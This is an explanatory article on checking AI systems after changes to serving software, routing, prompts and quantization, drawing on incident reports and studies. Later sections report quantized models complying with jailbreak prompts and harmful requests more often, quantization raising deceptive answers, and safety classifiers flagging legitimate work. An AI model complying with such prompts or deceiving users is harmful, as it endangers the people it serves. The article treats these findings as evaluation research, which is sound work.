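# Verifying AI systems after changes to tools, routing or serving infrastructure

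## What an AI system is made of and what counts as a change

An AI system, as users encounter it, is a language model plus the software around it. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. Other components choose which model answers a request, assemble the text the model receives, turn its numerical output into words and connect it to outside programs such as databases and mail servers. Organisations usually evaluate a system before they release it. After release, they and the companies whose models and tools it depends on keep changing it, and many of these changes do not alter the weights.

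An AI system can behave differently even when its weights stay the same. Faults in serving software made Anthropic's Claude models worse for some users in 2025, and altered prompts and default settings did so again in 2026. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,319 school mathematics problems and varied only the maximum length of an answer. The model got 93.18% of the problems right with a limit of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but only 0.08% with a limit of eight, which every answer hit. After any change of this sort, somebody has to work out which old test results still hold and which tests to run again.

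### One request from start to finish

For example, a retailer might run a customer-service agent. An agent is a system in which a model can act through tools as well as write. The retailer rents a main model from a provider, keeps a cheaper fallback model in reserve, and connects four tools: order lookup, policy search, refund and email. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The order of the steps below varies between products.

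The message first reaches a router, which selects a model or server for each request. Under the retailer's rules, the router sends every request to the main model and uses the fallback when the main model fails or declines.

A safety classifier then screens the request for prohibited uses. According to *Refusals and fallback*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, a blocked request returns a successful response labeled "refusal", so code that checks only for errors will miss it. A developer can have Anthropic's service rerun the blocked request on a second model. The response includes the name of the model that answered, and later turns of the same conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour. Overload and server errors do not trigger this fallback, so the retailer has to write its own rule for those, which leaves its agent with fallback rules in two places.

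Next, the harness assembles the prompt from the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and a description of each tool. The harness is the software that supplies instructions, keeps the conversation history and carries out tool calls. A chat template then converts the prompt into a single sequence of tokens, with control tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* points out that formats differ between models, even those tuned from the same base. The main model and the fallback may therefore receive the same conversation in different forms.

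The inference engine, the program that runs the weights on the hardware, computes a score for every token that could come next. Sampling code then picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one weighted by the scores, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete or reaches its length limit.

For the broken lamp, the first output is probably a tool call containing the name "order lookup" and an order number in a fixed format. The model does not run the tool itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract under which the developer's code, or Anthropic's own servers for certain tools, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model receives the tool's description and result, but not its code. The harness then sends the longer conversation through the engine again. If the agent looks up the order, searches the policy, issues the refund, sends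 a confirmation and then answers, one customer message takes five passes through the model, and an odd result on the first can alter all the later ones.

### What a test result is evidence about

Suppose the retailer tests this agent in October on 500 past conversations and finds that it handles 96% correctly. The figure is evidence about one configuration, on one set of tasks, at one time. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, counts the weights, system prompt, sampling settings, document retrieval, filters, caching and routing as parts of the configuration. He starts from a formula of traditional software reliability:

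failure probability = Σ P(x) × O(x, f(x)), summed over all requests x

Here P(x) is how often users make request x, f(x) is the system's response, and O is 1 if that response is a failure and 0 otherwise. For a model that samples its output, O is the share of runs that fail. Each term can go out of date without the others.

The system f changes when anybody edits a component. The mix of requests, P, changes when the customers change. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. The same model's weighted average would be about 84% if four in five requests resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, and about 62% if those proportions were reversed. O changes when the tester changes how outputs are marked. Verma scored one fixed set of outputs with three rules for finding the final answer in the text,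 and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

A usable claim therefore has to specify its conditions. In Zhao's example, also a customer-support system, a given version is accepted only if there is 95% confidence that, for a stated period and within stated limits on change, fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a serious failure. Testing 119 conversations is enough if they are independent and none fails, because 0.975 to the power of 119 is just under 0.05. Those conversations support the claim for the version tested, but whether they are evidence about the next version depends on what changed.

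A system's score can vary between runs even when nothing has changed. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) reports seven runs of an unchanged financial research agent on the same 18 questions. Across those runs, the agent met between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria.

### The baseline record

Identifying a change requires a baseline, which is a record of the exact versions and settings to which a set of results applies. Without one, scores can be confusing. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model LLaMA 65B had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test, MMLU, because the testers had used different evaluation software. The paper proposes a common file format for results, and Verma proposes a more detailed record of each run. For the retailer's agent, these proposals come to roughly the following.

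| Item | What the retailer would record | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact identifier of the main model and of the fallback | Provider |
| Inference engine | Name, version, numerical precision and hardware | Provider |
| Chat template | A hash (a short code computed from the text) for each model | Provider |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the draw is), length limit, stopping rules | Retailer; provider for defaults |
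| System prompt | Full text and hash | Retailer |
| Routing rules | Conditions for each fallback and the order of models | Retailer and provider |
| Tool definitions | Name, description and argument format of all four tools | Retailer or tool's owner |
| Tool implementations | Code version of each tool, date of the policy documents | Retailer or tool's owner |
| Safety classifier | Version, or the test date if the provider gives no version | Provider |
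| Test itself | Tasks, number of runs, marking rules, version of any model that marks | Retailer |

Verma recommends an automatic check that rejects any record containing a moving label such as "main" instead of a fixed version. The tested configuration should also include any fallback models. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lets a tester name the fallback models for a run.

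A customer of a hosted model cannot fill in every row. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model identifier stay fixed, but adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a "system fingerprint" in each response, a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. The fingerprint changes when the customer alters the request settings, and may also change a few times a year when OpenAI makes updates. The customer can tell from a new fingerprint that something has changed, but not what. Batzner and colleagues' format explicitly marks fields that remain unknown, which is better than entering a plausible default that a later reader would take for a fact.

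### Who changes what, and who finds out

Changes differ in who makes them, whether anyone announces them, and whether the developer can reverse them. The retailer's agent could undergo all of these:

| Change | Who makes it | Notice to the retailer | Can the retailer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording in the system prompt | Retailer | Own change log | Yes |
| Higher limit in the refund tool | Retailer | Own change log | The limit, yes; refunds already paid, no |
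| Redirect of the main model's name to a successor | Provider | Perhaps a notice on a website | Only while the old model is still on offer |
| New safety classifier, same weights | Provider | Sometimes | No |
| New engine version, same weights | Provider | Rarely | No |
| New field name in order-lookup results | Tool's owner | Depends on the owner | No, though it can adapt its own code |

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) names two kinds of change that providers make. Version drift is a change in how a provider serves the same model, such as new infrastructure or a new filter. Product drift is a change in which model a name refers to. Anthropic's redeployment of Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 was version drift because it used a new safety filter with the old weights. Google caused product drift when it began answering requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. Google disclosed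 that redirect in a changelog dated 8 October 2026, but the responses did not reveal it.

Providers generally give little notice of changes. Facchini examined the documentation and contracts of five model providers and one hosting company and found that no contract guaranteed a stable model. Notice periods for retiring a standard model ranged from none to six months. He could compare promised and actual notice in two cases, OpenAI and Mistral, and both had promised six months but gave three.

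Some AI systems appear to change without notice. Facchini had models act as venture investors and judge start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. One OpenAI model, under an identifier that included its release date, favoured graduates of elite universities by 0.47 standard deviations in September 2025 and by 0.37 a year later, and its wider pattern of preferences had shifted by more than chance would explain. Another run five weeks later gave 0.38, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation for the earlier drop. The cause is unknown because the 2025 responses did not record which model had answered. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more abrupt change on a dated GPT-4o identifier, where an effect that averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight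 runs in June. The paper infers a silent model update, but a change in serving would look the same from outside.

A developer's release history can't replace retesting either. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed a deployed interviewing agent whose performance also changed at times when it had no recorded release.

### Kinds of test

Software engineers already have a vocabulary for testing systems made of many parts. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, adapted it to agents at BMW and Amazon Web Services. They arrange tests in a pyramid, with many lightweight tests at the bottom and a few resource-intensive ones at the top, and run each level only after the one below has passed.

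Component tests are the lowest level, and each checks one part with the rest absent or simulated. For the retailer, one such test calls the refund tool with a known order and checks the amount. Integration tests check how parts work together. In these tests, Kohl and colleagues often replace the model with a stand-in that returns scripted outputs. The stand-in can emit a refund request every time, and the test then checks that the harness passes on the right order number. This makes the test repeatable, but it cannot show whether the real model would have requested the refund. An end-to-end test sends the customer's complaint through the complete system, in the configuration that customers receive, and examines the results, including the refund and the email. Kohl and colleagues report that the lower-level tests helped their developers find the causes of failures faster, but they did not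 measure the gain.

A regression test, which the developer repeats after a change to check whether something that worked has stopped working, can be run at any of these levels. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of stored requests for which the old and new versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. If 12 of the retailer's 400 stored requests move from "refund" to "pass to a person", the share is 3%, and the developer knows which 12 conversations to read. This measure misses a wrong answer that replaces a right one, because both count as answers.

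Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it is fit for use. The retailer's specification might forbid refunds above €100 without human approval. An agent that never breaks this rule passes verification, but it may well fail validation if it asks each customer for the order number three times.

A long list of passed tests does not give a failure rate either. Zhao recalls a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults belonged to a class that surfaced, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that surfaces every five years.

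### When an old result carries over

In conventional computing, engineers can tell fairly well which results still hold after a change. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer of a computer system depends only on the interface of the layer below, not on its implementation, so engineers can replace one layer without disturbing the others. If the retailer moves its orders to a new database, and order lookup still accepts the same arguments and returns the same data at about the same speed, there is little reason to doubt the October results.

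The principle is much weaker for the model, because the interface specifies only the format of its inputs and outputs. Two models can share an interface, yet one refunds the lamp and the other asks for a photograph. Lin and colleagues propose firmer contracts between the layers of model-based systems, but their proposal is conceptual, without experiments.

Still, discarding every result after every change would be wasteful. In Facchini's study, the preference for elite graduates appeared in all sixteen runs, across five providers and thirteen months, and persisted when newer models replaced retired ones, but its size and form changed. DeepSeek's older model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. A year later, its successor funded them 33 points more often, but the difference in amounts had shrunk to about €9,400. An auditor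 would have been right to assume that the bias remained, but would have badly misjudged the new model by reusing the old figure or checking only the amounts.

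## Changes to the software and hardware that run the model

The serving stack is the hardware, compiler, inference engine, prompt formatting and sampling code that turn a model's weights into answers. The retailer's provider owns nearly all of it and may change it to save money, add capacity or fix a fault. A change to any part can alter what the refund agent does.

| Part | What it does | How a change can alter the answer |
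|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Joins the conversation into one sequence of tokens | The model continues the customer's message instead of replying to it |
| Parser | Picks tool calls out of the model's output | A valid refund request never reaches the harness |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many digits each calculation keeps | Two tokens with nearly equal scores swap places |
| Quantization | Stores weights or intermediate results in fewer bits | The model complies where it used to refuse, or the reverse |
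| Batching | Groups several users' requests into one calculation | The same request gets slightly different scores at busy and quiet times |
| Compiler | Translates the model's code into instructions for a chip | An optimisation gives wrong results for some input sizes |
| Sampling code | Picks the next token from the scores | The likeliest token drops out of the draw |

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

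A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, when the sampling code always picks the highest-scoring token. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported a test of Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights are public, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

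The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, the result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1.

To score a token, a chip adds up many long lists of numbers, and how it divides each list among its processors depends on how much other work it has. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list of four numbers. When it is the only list, two processors share it and the chip computes (a + b) + (c + d). When there are four lists, each processor takes whole lists and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two sums may differ in their last digits.

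Servers normally process many users' requests together in a batch whose size depends on traffic. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores as traffic changes. These differences usually don't change which token scores highest, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. The model then bases the rest of its answer on a different token.

A language model gives identical answers when the batch is identical, but users can't control which other requests are in the batch, so the same prompt can get different answers. A common explanation for this variation had been that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. However, Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results each time, and it points out that a model's usual calculations don't depend on which processor finishes first. *Understanding and Mitigating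 Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the GPUs also change the output. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of thought.

So if the retailer's agent answers one lamp complaint differently after an engine update, that is very weak evidence that the update had any effect.

### What deterministic inference offers and costs

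Thinking Machines Lab's remedy was to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, so that they always add in the same order. Zhao and colleagues define this property, batch invariance, as follows:

F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j whenever x_i = x′_j

Here F_n is a kernel applied to a batch X of n requests, and x_i is the request in position i. A request must get the same result regardless of the batch size, its position in the batch and the other requests. With kernels that meet this condition, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical. On one GPU with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, these kernels increased the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

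Two open-source inference engines soon offered the same feature. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang later that month. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, which its documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still labels a beta.

These modes may not make inference fully deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call inference deterministic if every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and initial sampler state produces bit-for-bit identical scores at each position. Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode gave identical scores in all 784 comparisons, against 282 with default settings. On Gemma 3 4B, it did so in only 209 or 447, depending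 on the version of the attention kernel. vLLM's list of validated models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so developers have reason to check that list before relying on the mode. Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, called Vosti, which passed every comparison on seven models. They proved formally that its scheduling and caching cannot affect the scores, given certain assumptions about the compiler and the chip.

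Estimates of how much batch invariance slows generation differ widely because they come from different engines and workloads. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode lengthened one generation step for 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds and cut throughput by up to 74%. Their system, CoRun, takes 32.6 milliseconds for the same step. It keeps the fast kernels but pads each batch to a fixed size with dummy entries, so that the chip always divides the work the same way. This suits large offline jobs but wastes a lot of computation when only a few requests are active.

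*LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in throughput when one request out of eleven required determinism, because the whole batch had to use the slower deterministic kernels. By contrast, *EigenAI* (2026) reports that deterministic kernels with a pinned software stack added about 1.8% to latency on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs.

*LLM-42* suggests that the overhead of deterministic inference may explain why operators mostly reserve it for debugging and verification. With it, an engineer who has changed only the scheduler or the cache can expect identical output, so any difference points to a fault. An operator can also replay the request behind a customer's complaint without recreating the traffic at the time.

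But the guarantee doesn't cover many of the changes that matter most, because Qin and colleagues exclude changes to number format, kernel configuration, compiler version and hardware. Their definition of determinism also doesn't require correct answers, so an engine that always returned zeros would meet it.

### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and offers it through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, so the same change may behave differently on different chips.

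On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. Short requests got worse answers there. At first, the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the distribution of requests among servers, happened to send more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

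The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some users were affected far more than average. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it took another two weeks to reach every platform.

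**Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to an English question might include a Thai word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

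The history of the top-k compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when engineers discovered that the most probable token sometimes vanished on TPUs when the temperature was zero. Before drawing a token, Claude's sampling code should discard only unlikely candidates, keeping the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time, so two steps of the same calculation could rank different tokens highest.

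In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic deployed a rewrite that corrected the mismatch. The workaround now seemed unnecessary, so the engineers removed it. But it had also been hiding a bug in another operation, approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but allows small errors among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this operation returned completely wrong results. The errors also depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on.

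Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though it could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4. It reversed the change for all three models and switched to an exact version of top-k, which was no longer much slower. The repair also altered behaviour slightly, and Anthropic warned that tokens near the threshold might now fall on the other side of it and that a few users might benefit from readjusting their sampling settings.

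### Why the checks missed them

Anthropic already ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also made spot checks, and it released changes to small "canary" groups before everyone else. But the benchmarks did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Many benchmarks score only the final answer, which can be correct even if there is a stray character in the middle of the solution.

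A fault that affects a small share of traffic also barely changes the average. Suppose misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than others (an invented figure). At 0.8% of traffic, they would raise the overall failure rate by only 0.16 points, well within the noise of most evaluations. A benchmark run on a correctly configured server would miss the problem, because the fault lay in how requests reached the servers. The same dilution affects canary releases. In this case, the misrouting became widespread only after a later change that seemed unrelated to answer quality.

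Users noticed the faults first and began complaining in early August, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Its privacy rules also restrict engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported, which made examples harder to find.

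Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken implementations, and it added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems, where they could catch a routing error, and to build better tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy. The postmortem does not quantify the drop in quality or give the number of requests that the two TPU faults affected, so the total damage is unclear.

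*RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's inference engine, which processes hundreds of trillions of tokens a day. Its engineers report that some correctness and caching bugs emerge only under sustained traffic, on mixed hardware or across a large fleet of servers, and may never show up in functional tests or small benchmarks. When they change a component that several models share, they choose which configurations to retest based on the model, the number format, how work is divided among chips and the serving path. They also check that every planned comparison was completed, because a test that silently failed to run looks much like one that found no problems.

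### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Anthropic's bugs affected a minority of requests and took weeks to find, but the failure was obvious at once when an engineer first ran the model Kimi K2 on vLLM. The Chinese company Moonshot AI makes Kimi K2 and publishes its weights so that anyone can serve it. For vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the engineer sent about 4,000 test requests to a vLLM server and compared the results with those from Moonshot's official service. The official service had produced 1,286 tool calls, all in a valid format. The vLLM server produced 248, of which 218 were valid.

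Most of the failures came from the chat template. The template should add a marker after the user's message to open the assistant's turn, but it does so only if the engine passes it a particular setting. For security reasons, vLLM passed only the settings that a model's template function declared by name. Kimi's function accepted this setting through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt then ended with the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of starting a reply. The engineer found the cause by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending in the result, which made most of the failures disappear.

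Empty messages caused a subtler error. When the assistant had called a tool in an earlier turn without writing any text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. The template was designed for plain text, so it copied the list into the prompt, including the brackets and quotation marks.

Finally, the parser was too strict. Kimi K2 gives its tool calls identifiers such as "functions.search:2". If the conversation contained older calls with identifiers in another style, the model sometimes wrote just "search:2". vLLM's parser then discarded the entire call because the identifier had no full stop, even though the rest of the call was valid. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by renaming old identifiers before they reach the model.

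Moonshot corrected its template, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. Successful calls rose in the next test, but the post gives two sets of figures. Its text lists 971 successful and 316 invalid calls (1,287 in total), while its table lists 1,007 and 318 (1,325 in total), so the figures may come from separate runs. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which publishes results for many hosts, lists 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325 in a table dated 15 November 2025.

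Moonshot's benchmark measures two things. One is whether a host calls tools on the same requests as the official service. Its score for this, F1, combines precision P (the share of the host's calls that the official service also made) and recall R (the share of the official service's calls that the host also made):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

After the repairs, vLLM had a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%, for an F1 of 83.57%. Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% when the company tested it repeatedly against the reference, because the model samples its answers. The repaired server therefore matched the official service's timing of tool calls about as closely as the official service matched its own across repeated tests.

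The other measure is the share of tool calls in a valid format, which was 76% for vLLM and 100% for the official service. The model sometimes called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the output to the available tools. vLLM had no such component at the time.

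A host can also pass on one measure and fail on the other. In the same round of tests, all 1,042 tool calls from the hosting company Groq were valid, but its F1 was 69.52%, below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot later built a broader test suite, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, and released it alongside the model Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had kept reporting odd benchmark scores for an earlier model, K2 Thinking. Many of these scores came from wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p threshold of 0.95. However, differences between official and third-party services persisted and proved widespread. Someone who gets a poor answer from a third-party host can't easily tell whether the model or the hosting caused it.

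The suite consists of six checks:

| Check | What it tests | What it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-Verification | Limits on temperature, top-p and other settings | Hosts that fail to enforce them; a host must pass before the other checks begin |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, in about five minutes | A broken pipeline for images |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Errors in how the host prepares images for the model |
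| AIME2025 | Competition mathematics with very long answers | Cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss |
| K2VV ToolCall | Timing and format of tool calls | Tool errors, which compound over an agent's many steps |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks | Faults that surface when an agent does a whole job |

Moonshot has not released the SWE-Bench check because it depends on a separate sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). The checks took about 15 hours when run one after another on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each, or about 240 GPU-hours. A host could reasonably run them before launching a model, but probably not before every small engine update. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models for testing and plans a public leaderboard, hoping that publicity will encourage hosts to care about accuracy.

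None of the six checks covers refusals, so a host could pass them all even if its copy of the model complied with harmful requests much more often than the original.

### Quantization and refusals

Quantization saves memory by storing numbers in fewer bits. A 4-bit copy of a model rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space. The rounding changes the weights, although the copy has had no further training. People who make such copies usually check that the copies are still capable, but assume that they still refuse what the original refused.

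Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this assumption on three small chat models. One test used 400 "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a model into complying. The original version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them, and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so the lower rate isn't simply an improvement in safety.

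Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, shifted in the opposite direction on a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. An automated judge rated 18.0% of the original's continuations as harmful, compared with 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's. Human labels showed a larger increase of 19.4 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33). The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift on either test.

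Kaya used 8-bit copies as a control. On the test with supplied openings, these copies changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates barely moved because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. The measure proposed in *RADE*, the share of stored requests whose type of outcome changes, compares outputs one by one, so it could flag a harmless update. It needs to be used with a comparison of the overall rates.

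The shift depends on the particular rounding errors in the weights, not just their size. When Kaya shuffled the errors or replaced them with random noise of the same size, the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the shift. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how a copy will behave. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5.

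An operator can also affect a model's refusals without changing its weights. During a conversation, the engine stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache, which the operator can compress through a serving setting. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this with 320 requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. Mistral 7B normally refused 114 of them (35.6%). With a 4-bit cache, it complied with 23 of those 114 but refused about 16 others that it had previously answered, so the total number of refusals hardly changed. With a 2-bit cache, it complied with 82.5% of the requests it had originally refused. For Gemma 2 9B, a 4-bit cache turned only 0.4% of refusals into compliance, but a 2-bit cache turned 91.8%.

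Quantization can also affect safety behaviours other than refusal. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), one form of 4-bit quantization raised a model's rate of deceptive answers by 11 percentage points, to 53.67%, and its compliance with unsafe requests by 4.33 points, to 19%. Another method, AWQ, raised deception by only 2.66 points and lowered unsafe compliance by 3.67 points.

Ordinary quality tests often fail to reveal these shifts. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) evaluated 51 combinations of model and number format for both quality and safety. In nine of them, quality improved or stayed within two points of the baseline while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. In the most extreme case, a copy of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ, a popular quantization method, scored 8.49 points higher than the original on a measure of text quality, but its refusal rate for harmful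 requests was 68.18 points lower. Seven of the eleven copies made with GPTQ or AWQ, another quantization method, maintained their quality but refused far less often.

Kadadekar and Kaya both conclude that operators need to test the safety of a quantized copy directly. The largest models they tested had around seven billion parameters, so their percentages may not apply to the much bigger models behind most commercial services.

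## Changes to routing, prompts and default settings

A provider can also change what users receive without changing the weights or the inference engine. It can send some requests to another model, add a sentence to the instructions or lower a default setting. Such changes are easy to make, and they are hard to notice because the system still answers fluently.

### Why a wrong route looks like success

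Companies switch between models or servers for several reasons, and one product may combine them:

| Reason | Example | What triggers the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 | The router predicts that a question needs longer reasoning |
| Cost | The same product | A user reaches a usage limit, and a smaller model takes over |
| Availability | Sentry's automatic error summaries | A group of servers returns repeated errors |
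| Safety | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.3-Codex | A classifier flags a request as possibly dangerous |

The status code 200, which a web service attaches to a successful response, shows that a server accepted the request and returned an answer, but not that the intended model wrote it. Ordinary monitoring counts errors and measures delays, so it doesn't detect a fluent answer from the wrong model. The short requests that Anthropic misrouted in 2025 also received ordinary answers.

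Another example is OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for signs of hacking and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors sometimes flag legitimate work. When it wrote the page, only an alpha version of its command-line tool showed users when they had been rerouted, although the request logs named the model that had answered.

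On 12 February 2026, a user noticed that the coding tool had become slower and felt different, and turned on its logs. The user's forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), reproduces a log entry with the status "completed", no error and the model name GPT-5.2. One post can't establish how often this happened or whether the safety monitors were responsible, but it illustrates how little a rerouted response differs from other responses.

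Like Anthropic's misrouting, a low rate of rerouting barely changes average scores. If a share r of requests goes to a fallback, the overall success rate S is:

S = (1 − r) × a + r × b

Here a is the main model's success rate on the requests it keeps, and b is the fallback's success rate on those it takes over. The average also doesn't show who is affected. If the name of a drain cleaner the retailer sells triggers a chemistry classifier, the customers who bought it may all get the weaker fallback, while S hardly changes.

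### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of security organisations. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Fable's outputs). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user received a notice.

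Anthropic had tuned the classifiers cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. In its early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. But fallback rates differed greatly between users. Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist might rarely have reached Fable.

The route also depended on how people accessed the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's own applications switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. Developers who called Fable through the API, the interface for other companies' software, got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback. Claude Code switched automatically, but it recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer text.

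Independent testers therefore had to decide how to score flagged questions. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and included those answers in Fable's score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus's answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. The two scores were nearly the same on its overall index (75.14% and 74.92%). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% with Opus's answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. If both figures come from the same run, Opus correctly answered 37.62% of all the questions after Fable's classifiers had blocked them.

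Both GPQA scores are useful, though neither measures the underlying model in isolation. The higher one approximates the performance that users of Anthropic's application would have received, and the lower one the performance that developers without a fallback would have received.

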